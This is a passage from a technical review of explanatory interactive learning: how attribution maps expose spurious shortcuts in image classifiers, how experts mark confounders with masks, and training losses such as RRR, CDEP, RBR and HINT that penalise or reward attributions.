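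The second row represents a user who does not know the signal and sees only ordinary images. High values are bad here because they mean the spurious network's maps look normal. Guided backpropagation did worst. The other three explainers scored below 0.4 on the tag, so their maps differed between the two networks. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. That is reasonable, since a user has only one network and no normal network to compare it with, and the score does not show whether the difference comes from the tag or from training a second network.

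The third row measures false alarms. High values mean that a normal network's maps resemble those of a network that uses the signal. The dog pictures are the most striking case. With input gradients, similarity to the ideal map of the tag was 0.71 for the spurious network's maps and 0.76 for the normal network's, so the explainer marked the tag at least as clearly for a network that did not use it. An expert who saw only the normal network's map would have wrongly concluded that the network used the tag.

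The study also covered two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the planted signals, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts did not reveal that a network was using a planted signal. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It revealed the signals only when the researchers chose a test image that contained one.

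200 people judged dog-breed networks using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, the predictions alone. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

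| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the spurious network, and only when they had been warned. The explanations did have some effect on the unwarned group, lowering its median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, but a 3 means undecided. People shown influential training images gave the normal network the same median rating, so the images made people more doubtful without helping them tell the two networks apart.

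The participants were not specialists examining data from their own field, and a quarter of them were unfamiliar with machine learning. A plant physiologist may well notice more than they did, but expertise in plants does not help with a signal that the map does not show.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even when people cannot see it. They first criticised the similarity measures because, on a simple set of drawn shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the detection measure, barely below a perfect explainer's 1.000. This failure depends on the kind of image, since Adebayo's team had found almost no similarity between random images, but it shows that a high score means little without a baseline.

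Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to predict, from a single explanation, which kind of network it came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information.

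Every explainer scored above 0.5. On a dataset of coloured three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients scored 1.00 for the square, 0.996 for the stripe and 0.987 for the noise. On flat shapes they scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential training images did slightly better. The classifier even succeeded on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

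The two studies are compatible because Adebayo's team tested what people notice, while Cardozo's team tested what a trained classifier can extract. The imagined user did not know the signal, but the classifier had learned it from 70 networks with exactly that shortcut. A biologist with a new dataset would not have that advantage. The result is a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it does not yet give an expert a method for finding a new confounder.

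When maps show a confounder poorly, testing the dataset can be more practical. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can tell COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The approach covers only the shortcuts that someone has thought to list, and a particular network may not use a shortcut that the dataset contains.

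### Tracing a mistake to the training images

A network that relies on a shortcut can also make mistakes when the shortcut feature is missing, and an attribution map can mark only what is in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. On pictures without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep, so the user could not learn the cause of the mistake from its map.

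Their method, training feature attribution, looks for the cause in the training data. It first scores how strongly each training example $z$ affects the prediction for a test example $z^*$, by comparing the directions in which the two would push the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S(z,z^*)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^*)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. If the directions agree, a training step on $z$ also improves the prediction for $z^*$. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image to map the regions responsible for the influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps marked the square.

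Bacha and George also tested the maps numerically. They took 1,000 pairs of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with one training image and one test image in each pair. They kept the 20% of the training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The pixels the maps ranked highest therefore do matter for learning, at least over a single step.

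The sheep example assumes that the user has test pictures without the red square. In a dataset like the sugar beet images, every held-out picture also contains the confounder, so there may be no mistake to trace. The method is most useful once a model has started to fail on new data and its users want to know why.

### Shortcuts in models that learn without labels

Many scientific projects now start from a large model that someone else trained without task labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small classifier for the task then uses these numbers. The wrong reason can therefore arise in the large model, before the expert uses any of their own data.

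Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined PubMedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and their captions. The COVID-19 classifier they trained on its representations had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The classifier made no mistakes on images from an American hospital, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images from an online collection.

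A representation has no label whose score an explainer could divide among the pixels. The team instead explained why the model treated two images as similar. Their method, BiLRP, runs layer-wise relevance propagation for each number $\Phi_k$ in the representation and combines the results for images $x$ and $x'$:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

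The result is a score for every pair of regions, with one region from each image. For two COVID-19 patients, the highest scores connected the text annotations on their radiographs. The images were correctly rated as similar, since both patients had the disease, but for the wrong reason.

The same analysis of CLIP, a general model of photographs and captions, found that two pictures of garbage trucks were similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Inserting the logo into every picture in a truck classification task lowered the accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, ignored the logo, but on pictures of fish they responded to the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training methods and less to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture is very helpful for that. The text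 becomes a wrong reason only when someone uses the representation for another task, such as diagnosing a disease or recognising a truck.

Their last example is relevant to the blur that the explainers missed in Adebayo's study. A simple model detected manufacturing defects by comparing each product photograph with photographs of intact products. Its pixel maps mostly marked the defects, along with a faint, hard-to-interpret scatter over the background. The team then rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and computed the attributions for these patterns. The scatter came from the finest patterns, which are largely noise. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs that smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. A confounder that is invisible in a pixel map may be easy to see when the explanation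 uses units other than pixels.

### How much evidence is enough

An expert who calls a reason wrong claims that the model relies on a feature and that the feature is irrelevant to the question. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

A map can suggest that a model relies on a feature but can't establish it, as the false alarms on the dog pictures show. A change to the input is much stronger evidence if it alters the output on many images and a similar change elsewhere does not, as in DeGrave's test with the letters. If inserting a tag changes the answer, the tag can override the rest of the picture. The model may still use the tag even if removing it changes nothing, because it may have other evidence for the same answer. How large an effect should count is a matter of judgement. A cutoff score of 0.85 makes sense for picking out clear cases in an experiment, but a tag that changes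 one diagnosis in ten would already worry hospital staff.

No experiment on the model can establish that a feature is irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues leave that decision to experts in the field, and it is not always easy. DeGrave's team found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest radiograph, and that this ability carries over to other hospitals. If men and women in the data had COVID-19 at different rates, a network could use sex to improve its predictions, and it would still do well on outside data with the same difference. A doctor who wants the best estimate of a patient's risk might accept that reason, but a radiologist who wants to know what the lungs show would have to reject it.

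## What the expert tells the model

Once an expert has decided that a network relies on an irrelevant feature, they have to express that judgement in a form the training program can use. For images this is usually a mask that marks what the network should ignore or what it should use. The expert can mark images one at a time or state a rule that covers all of them, and software can help draw the masks. These choices affect how much the expert has to know, how long the work takes and how much harm a mistake can do.

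### Marking the wrong reason or the right one

In the basic loop that Schramowski and colleagues describe, the expert corrects only what the explanation shows. This keeps the task small, because the expert can skip irrelevant parts that the network isn't using. But a network that has stopped using a source tag may start using the padding around the photograph. The expert had no reason to mark the padding earlier, when its score was zero, and now has to make a second correction. A full mask, like those in the sugar beet study, covers all the irrelevant parts in advance.

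Experts can instead mark what is relevant. *Attri-Net* (2024), a medical image classifier, can learn from boxes or outlines that experts draw around signs of disease, and training pushes its attributions into those regions. Marking a region as relevant does not necessarily rule out the rest of the image. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* that one existing training loss rewards importance inside the marked region without limiting it elsewhere, so it does not discourage the network from also using a confounder.

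A scientist can often tell that a model's reason is wrong without knowing the right one, because the two judgements need different knowledge. The plant physiologist in the sugar beet study could rule out the agar as evidence of infection because she knew it came from the laboratory, not the plant. To mark the right reason on a leaf disc without visible spots, she would have had to know what an early infection looks like, which the project was trying to find out.

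Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue instead that pointing to the right reason is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make, and that someone who already knows the confounder would do better to remove it from the data. One of their tasks is to distinguish indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks. The two birds look almost identical except for beak size, so a small square around the beak is enough to explain the label.

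Which is easier depends largely on the task. Ornithologists already know how to tell the two birds apart, whereas nobody could have drawn the equivalent square on a symptomless leaf. But Tao and Shokri's objection does apply to confounders inside the leaf, which the expert may not think to look for.

Both kinds of mask identify a place in the image, not a property of what is there. Teso and colleagues give the example of an attribution map that highlights a red sports car. The model may have responded to the object being a car, a sports car or red, and an expert who objects only to the colour cannot express that with a mask. Feedback on concepts, such as "red", avoids this problem if the model represents the concept separately.

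### What the feedback costs

Feedback takes the least effort when it is a rule that a program can apply to every image. The sugar beet team could use such a rule because theirs, about the background, had no exceptions and the leaf was easy to separate from the agar. The horse photographs take more work because a person or a program has to find the ones with a source tag.

Rules are also useful when the model's explanation is a list of rules, such as "approve the loan if the salary is above 50,000 and the applicant is older than 24". Teso and colleagues note that changing one condition affects many cases at once, and that the effect is easier to predict than when changing a feature's weight. However, different experts may supply conflicting rules. A mistaken rule also causes the same error in every case it covers, while errors in separately drawn masks may partly cancel out.

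If experts have to mark images individually, boxes are much cheaper than exact outlines. Rao and colleagues found that boxes could guide a network even when they were too large or when only 1% of the training images had them. Tao and Shokri price a label at 1.2 cents and a box at 3.6 cents. An image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label, so boxes save money if they reduce the number of images needed to less than a quarter. Tao and Shokri estimate that boxes reduce it to between a third and a tenth. These prices are for routine annotation, and a plant physiologist's time costs far more.

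Experts may not need to explain every class. In one of Tao and Shokri's experiments, networks learned to distinguish drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. The researchers then tested the networks on the heads alone. With 100 training images, only 10 of them foxes, the average accuracy was 57.3% without explanations, 64.2% with explanations for the foxes and 65.7% with explanations for all the images. The 10 fox explanations thus provided most of the benefit. With 1,000 training images and the same proportion of foxes, the explanations no longer helped.

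Software can reduce the drawing further. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) describes a tool that lets annotators click on outlines the Segment Anything Model has already found and merge them into a mask. How much time such tools save is less certain. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review, discusses a timed comparison for MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. The comparison involved few annotators, who used the methods in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the difference. The expert must still decide which of the outlined objects are irrelevant.

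Another way to save labour is to ask for feedback during training, when the network's current mistakes are visible. In *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance* by Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026), the expert marks only a few points where the current explanation is irrelevant, and the program estimates the relevant region from them. This approach matched or outperformed methods that had the full masks from the start, and it needed fewer interactions. However, the expert was simulated, so the experiment did not measure how long a person would take or how often they would mark the wrong point.

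### When the expert is wrong

A feature that looks irrelevant may be a real signal that nobody knew about. Schramowski and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and found strategies beyond traditional human knowledge. An expert who rejected every unfamiliar reason would have rejected those strategies. Teso and colleagues add that errors in feedback on explanations can do more damage than wrong labels, because an explanation carries more information than a label.

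When an expert attributes a feature to the way the data was collected, researchers can test the claim by collecting the data differently. If the expert is right, the feature should stop predicting the label. To find out whether the agar in the sugar beet study differed because of its batch or because of the infected tissue, the researchers could pour all the plates from one batch, assign healthy and inoculated discs to them at random, and leave some plates empty. If the difference between the two groups disappeared, it probably came from the original plates, and if it remained, it probably came from the tissue or its treatment. In the second case, the plant scientists would have a new finding to investigate, even if they still wanted a network that worked without using the agar.

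The existing images could also provide some evidence, because the team photographed each disc on five consecutive days. A difference between batches should be present on the first day and stay roughly constant, whereas a substance leaking from infected tissue should build up. The researchers could also check whether, among inoculated discs of the same age and batch, the suspicious feature predicts which symptomless discs later develop spots. A difference between batches could not explain such a link.

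When a new experiment is impossible, as with old radiographs, researchers can check whether the feature still predicts the disease among images from one machine at one hospital. If it does, differences between hospitals or machines cannot fully explain why the feature is predictive. Testing the feature on data from elsewhere also helps, although a feature such as a patient's sex can predict well everywhere and still be irrelevant to the question.

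These checks will sometimes be inconclusive, and then it makes sense to keep the original network alongside the revised one and compare them as new data arrives. One of the principles Teso and colleagues list for this kind of system is that a user's changes should be easy to reverse, and there is good reason to follow it when a feature might be a discovery.

If the explanation is unfaithful, the highlighted region may be an artefact of the explainer, so an expert who correctly marks it as irrelevant may still give the network no useful information.

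### How well people correct explanations

Most studies of XIL simulate the user, often as someone who never makes mistakes. Real users see explanations one after another, and early impressions may affect how they judge later ones. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested for such order effects with 713 people across two experiments.

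Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. There was no classifier, so the researchers could decide when the box was wrong. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each, and the box was correct on 60% of the images for everyone. In one group, this share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. In another it fell from 80% to 40%, and in a third it stayed the same.

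The order in which participants saw errors made little difference. In all three groups, their boxes covered 75% to 76% of the correct area on average, and they rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness almost the same. The clearest effect was for wrong boxes on difficult images, where the boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. These people had apparently become slightly less willing to follow the classifier.

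In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group. After a fake update, everyone saw the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. In that session, the groups agreed with the classifier equally often and gave it similar ratings. Their corrections differed by at most two percentage points on the wrong boxes.

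Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for XIL. An earlier study by Mahsan Nourani's group found that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, but those participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system's output. The new task is closer to XIL in both respects. However, its subject is much easier to recognize than that of a scientific task, since everyone knows what a face looks like. A plant physiologist who is unsure what an early infection looks like may depend more on first impressions.

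The errors unrelated to order may matter more in practice. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 69% of the correct area when the classifier's box was wrong and 80% when it was right. The average was 62% on difficult images and 88% on easy ones. The experiment used blur and a time limit to make the task hard, but people were least accurate on the explanations that most needed correcting. A method that assumes perfect masks may therefore perform worse with real users than in simulations.

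### Reading too much into an explanation

Users can also misunderstand what an explanation shows. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw three kinds of explanation: the importance of each feature to one applicant's score, the smallest changes that would produce a better score, and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied (ICE curves).

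The interviewees mostly understood what each explanation displayed, but they used it to answer questions it could not answer. Four assumed that if a feature had lowered the score, increasing that feature would raise it. Seven thought the features in the smallest set of changes must be the most important. All nine ranked the features by the shape of their curves. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people tended to pick a favourite and read the others as confirming it.

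The researchers then tested 316 people online, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person studied one kind of explanation and answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation did not contain the answers to six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits. For some of them, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that answered their question. The table gives the share of these six questions that participants recognised as unanswerable.

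| Practice before the test | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The participants were laypeople working with tables of credit data, and they did not correct the model, so these percentages may not apply to scientists who examine images. The type of mistake is still relevant because an attribution map also explains feature importance for one prediction. An expert who sees agar highlighted on one disc may conclude that the network uses agar on all discs or that it would change its answer without it. The map supports neither conclusion. Even with the best chatbot, participants missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions, so a short warning about attribution maps is unlikely to be enough.

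A series of explanations can mislead even if each one is accurate. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) examines what happens when the program chooses which cases to show the user. Programs often choose cases the model is uncertain about. If the model is confidently wrong about some other group of cases, the user may never see one of them and may assume the explanations so far give a complete picture. The paper calls the resulting gap between the model's apparent and actual quality "narrative bias".

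Their remedy is to summarize the whole model as a short list of rules, typically 5 to 30, and let the user look for cases that contradict it. In their simulations, this avoided overstating the model's quality. They did not test it on people, so the study supports the argument that users could be misled this way but does not measure how often they are. A short list of rules also only approximates a deep network. Adding rules makes the list more accurate but harder to read, and it may miss a shortcut that affects few cases.

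### The trust survey

Schramowski and colleagues also studied how explanations affect trust, in an online survey of 106 people. The participants saw 30 black-and-white images of three by three pixels and knew the correct rule in advance: an image was positive if both top corners were white. For each image, they saw the answer of a simulated AI and the correct label. The AI got 50% of the first ten images right, 70% of the next ten and 100% of the last ten. (The article's figure gives 75% for the middle block, which is impossible with ten images.)

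One group of 33 participants saw no explanations. For the other two groups, red dots marked the two pixels that were supposedly most important. In the group of 36, the dots were always on the two top corners from the sixth image onwards, which matched the correct rule. In the group of 37, they were always on the two top right pixels from the twelfth image onwards, which matched a wrong rule. After each block, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted that the AI had learned the correct rule.

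Trust rose significantly by the last block in the groups that saw no explanations or correct ones. It did not change significantly in the group that saw the wrong rule, although the AI's answers improved just as much. This group also scored significantly lower than each of the others on a longer trust questionnaire at the end. The other two groups did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that correct explanations increased trust more than accurate answers alone did.

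The survey shows that people can withhold trust from an accurate model when its explanations are visibly wrong. The errors were easy to see because the participants knew the rule and had only nine pixels to check. The participants gave no corrections, so the survey measures trust and not the quality of a revision. Correcting a model may itself affect trust. A 2020 study by Donald Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate.

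## Penalising or rewarding attributions during training

A mask affects a network only through the training loss, the number that training minimises. The most direct way to use a mask is to compute an attribution map for each training example, compare it with the mask, and add a term to the loss that grows with the mismatch. The explainer must be differentiable, so that training can compute which weight changes would improve the map. It must also be fast, because each pass through the data needs a new map for every masked example. Most attribution penalties therefore use gradients. Ross and colleagues timed an input gradient at 0.000045 seconds per explanation on their digit images, more than 30,000 times faster than LIME, which took 1.54 seconds.

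### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The "right for the right reasons" (RRR) loss from 2017 has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1\,L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk},\qquad L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the components of the input, such as pixels. The first term, $L_{\text{answers}}$, is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability $\hat y$. In $L_{\text{reasons}}$, the mask $A$ is 1 where the expert has marked a component as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The term sums the squared gradients at the marked components, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much this sum counts. The last term, weight decay, is standard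 and keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

If an example's mask is all zeros, the penalty does not apply to that example, so the expert does not have to annotate the whole dataset. A mask of all ones penalises every gradient, a technique that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used in 1992 to improve generalisation.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant areas instead of enlarging them in relevant ones. Even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be. They penalised the gradients of log-probabilities because this worked best in practice, and summed the log-probabilities over all classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

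The two-class case shows what the sum does. Let $p$ be the probability of one class and $z$ its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability by $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}-p\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}=(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

The penalty on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is zero when the network is undecided ($p=0.5$), however strongly the logit depends on the masked pixel. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, the penalty approaches the full squared gradient of the logit. The gradient of the probability itself, $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, almost disappears when the network is confident. Training makes the network confident about most examples, so a penalty on probabilities would fade just as the network's rule became fixed.

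Test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with a planted confounder, rose from 55% to about 96% with masks over the grey squares, matching the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits. On the mixed iris and tumour data, accuracy became almost the same with and without the flower measurements. On the 5 by 5 coloured images, masking the corners made the network learn the top-row rule. This needed masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included masked examples.

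Ross and colleagues also found a way to start without an expert's mask. They trained a network, marked the components where its gradients were largest, and trained a new network with those components masked. They repeated this, adding to the mask each time. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored normal accuracy, although nobody had pointed out the squares. In later rounds, some networks went back to using the squares. An expert can choose among the accurate networks this produces, which rely on different reasons. That may be easier than drawing a mask, but somebody still has to recognise the right reason.

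### A linear example

A small model shows exactly what the penalty does. Suppose we want to predict a number $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 from two features. In the training data, the decoy $x_2$ equals $y$, while the real feature $x_1$ is $y$ plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The model is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its gradient with respect to the decoy is $w_2$, so training with a gradient penalty minimises

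$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2\big]+\lambda w_2^2=(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+\lambda w_2^2 .$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $w_1=4\lambda/(1+5\lambda)$ and $w_2=1/(1+5\lambda)$. The table's last column shows the error on new data in which the decoy has the same variance but is unrelated to $y$.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on real feature | Weight on decoy | Squared error, decoy equals $y$ | Squared error, decoy unrelated to $y$ |
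|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Without a penalty, the model relies only on the decoy, because the decoy has no noise. As $\lambda$ grows, the model relies more on the real feature, and its error rises on data like the training set but falls on the new data. Choosing $\lambda$ using held-out data from the original source would therefore lead to $\lambda=0$. No finite $\lambda$ brings the decoy's weight to exactly zero, because a very small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty and still reduces the error a little.

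In this linear model, the explanation is the same as the rule because the gradient with respect to the decoy is $w_2$ at every input. A smaller gradient therefore means the model uses the decoy less everywhere. A deep network's gradient varies between inputs, so a small gradient at the training examples does not guarantee a small one elsewhere.

### The penalty on the last convolutional layer

For the sugar beet images, Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty from the pixels to the activations $h$ of the last convolutional layer, the layer from which Grad-CAM computes its maps:

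$$\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 .$$

The mask now refers to the coarse cells of that layer instead of individual pixels. The class weights $c_k$, which also appear in the cross-entropy, compensate for the unequal numbers of healthy and inoculated discs. They also move the point where the penalty vanishes, which with two classes is where the probability of class 1 equals $c_1/(c_1+c_2)$. The article gives the class sizes as about 26% healthy and 74% inoculated. If the weights were inversely proportional to these sizes, the penalty on a disc would vanish when the network gave it a 74% chance of being healthy.

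The penalty applies to the gradients used to compute the Grad-CAM map, not to the map itself. Because Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient over the whole grid, a background cell can be highlighted even if its own gradient is zero. Some networks also average each feature map into a single number before they classify the image, which gives all the cells of that map the same gradient, so the penalty could not lower the gradient on the background without lowering it on the leaf. VGG networks avoid this problem because their later layers have separate weights for each cell.

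Schramowski's team used the older version, with input gradients, for the PASCAL horses. They fine-tuned a pretrained VGG network on 1,470 images of horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs, and tested it on another 782. Only horse pictures carried the source tag, and the uncorrected network's maps highlighted it. After training with masks over the tags, the example maps no longer highlighted them, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

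Some loss of accuracy is expected, because the test pictures also carry the tags and a network that ignores them loses useful information. But if horses made up about a fifth of the test images and a fifth of the horses had a tag, tagged horses would be only about 4% of the test set. Misclassifying all of them would not quite explain a fall of five points, so the penalty probably harmed the network in some way besides making it ignore the tag. The team did not report how the corrected network classified horses with the tag removed, or other animals with the tag added.

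### Penalties based on other explainers

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which Laura Rieger and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how much a whole group of pixels contributes to the output. They applied it to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches lie beside many benign lesions but no malignant ones. The method splits every activation in the network into a part $\beta$ that comes from the patch and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. At each ReLU, it uses the rule

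$$\beta'=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta),\qquad \gamma'=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta).$$

If the patch contributes 2 and the lesion contributes −1, the unit outputs 1, and the rule assigns 2 to the patch and −1 to the lesion. Carrying the split through to the last layer gives the patch's share of the class score, which the penalty pushes towards zero. Unlike an input gradient, this share reflects the patch as it actually appears, including the joint effect of its pixels. However, the split is partly a convention, because computing the lesion's part first would assign 0 to the lesion and 1 to the patch.

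Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if someone altered one of its training examples. Their method, RBR, combines two scores for each pixel. The input gradient $g_{nd}$ measures how much the pixel affects the prediction, and the influence score $I_{nd}$ measures how much changing the pixel would affect the network's weights. The penalty is

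$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\big(A_{nd}\,I_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2,$$

so it is large only where both scores are large. A full influence function requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. Shao's team replaced this matrix with the identity and kept only the derivative of the training loss with respect to both the pixels and the weights. On Decoy MNIST, a complete training run took nine minutes, compared with seven for RRR.

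They tested the correction on PASCAL pictures of horses and dogs. In one test they replaced the tag region with random values, and in the other they replaced everything else. The table gives the balanced accuracies.

| Randomised part | No correction | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag region | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Everything else | 74% | 65% | 76% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that RBR corrected the network better, because it scored highest without the tag, and higher without the tag than without the animal. This is less convincing given the second row, where the RBR network still scored 76% with the animal removed, slightly more than the uncorrected network, whereas RRR lowered the score to 65%. RBR seems to have taught the network more about the animals without making it depend less on the tag region. That region must also contain clues other than the tag, because a rule using only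 the tag would score about 60% if a fifth of the horses had tags, as in the full benchmark. On colour images of the sugar beet leaves, RBR did better on both tests.

They also report that RBR makes networks more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. But they generated those changes using influence functions, which RBR's penalty trains the network to keep small, so the test favours RBR.

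### Rewarding the right region

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used human feedback to raise the importance of relevant image regions in visual question answering, where a network answers a question about a picture. The network can take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question. For example, it can answer "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas, without using the picture.

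Human importance-aware network tuning (HINT) divides the picture into regions that probably contain objects and gives each region two scores. The human score comes from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. If $E_i$ is the average attention inside the region and $E_o$ the average outside, the score is $E_i/(E_i+E_o)$. The network's score $\alpha$ is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. Since the two scores have different scales, HINT compares only how they rank the regions:

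$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in S}\big|\alpha^{r'}-\alpha^{r}\big|+\lambda L_{\text{task}} .$$

$S$ contains the pairs that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the ordinary task loss, so a larger value gives the explanations less weight. Selvaraju's team set $\lambda$ to 10.

They tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport ...?" might be tennis in the training set and volleyball in the test set. Accuracy reached 46.73%, about seven points higher than the same network without HINT and 5.6 points higher than the best earlier method for that type of network. The team had human maps for only 6% of the training data, or 40,554 pairs of images and questions.

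Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights did not reduce its reliance on the wording. These weights control how much of each region the network passes to its later layers, but those layers can still ignore it. A gradient covers the whole path from the region to the answer, but HINT ranks only the picture's regions, and no term in its loss penalises using the question's wording. The loss makes the network more sensitive to the picture, which may or may not make it rely less on the wording.

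### Strength, computing cost and coarse masks

Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out data fails when that data contains the confounder, as in the linear example. Ross and colleagues instead suggest increasing $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about equal. In their test, accuracy on data without the shortcut also peaked there, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger value, the penalty outweighed the cross-entropy and the network did no better than guessing.

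A good penalty weight for one method is no guide to a good weight for another. On the horse and dog pictures, Shao's team used 1 for RRR and 10,000,000 for RBR, because the penalised quantities differ so much in size. The rule of equal terms is a sensible starting point, but following it doesn't show whether the network has stopped using the confounder.

Rao and colleagues trained each combination of network, explainer and loss with three strengths and kept every version that no other version beat on all their measures. This makes the trade-off between accuracy and explanations visible and leaves the choice to the user. Their preferred loss maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box around the object:

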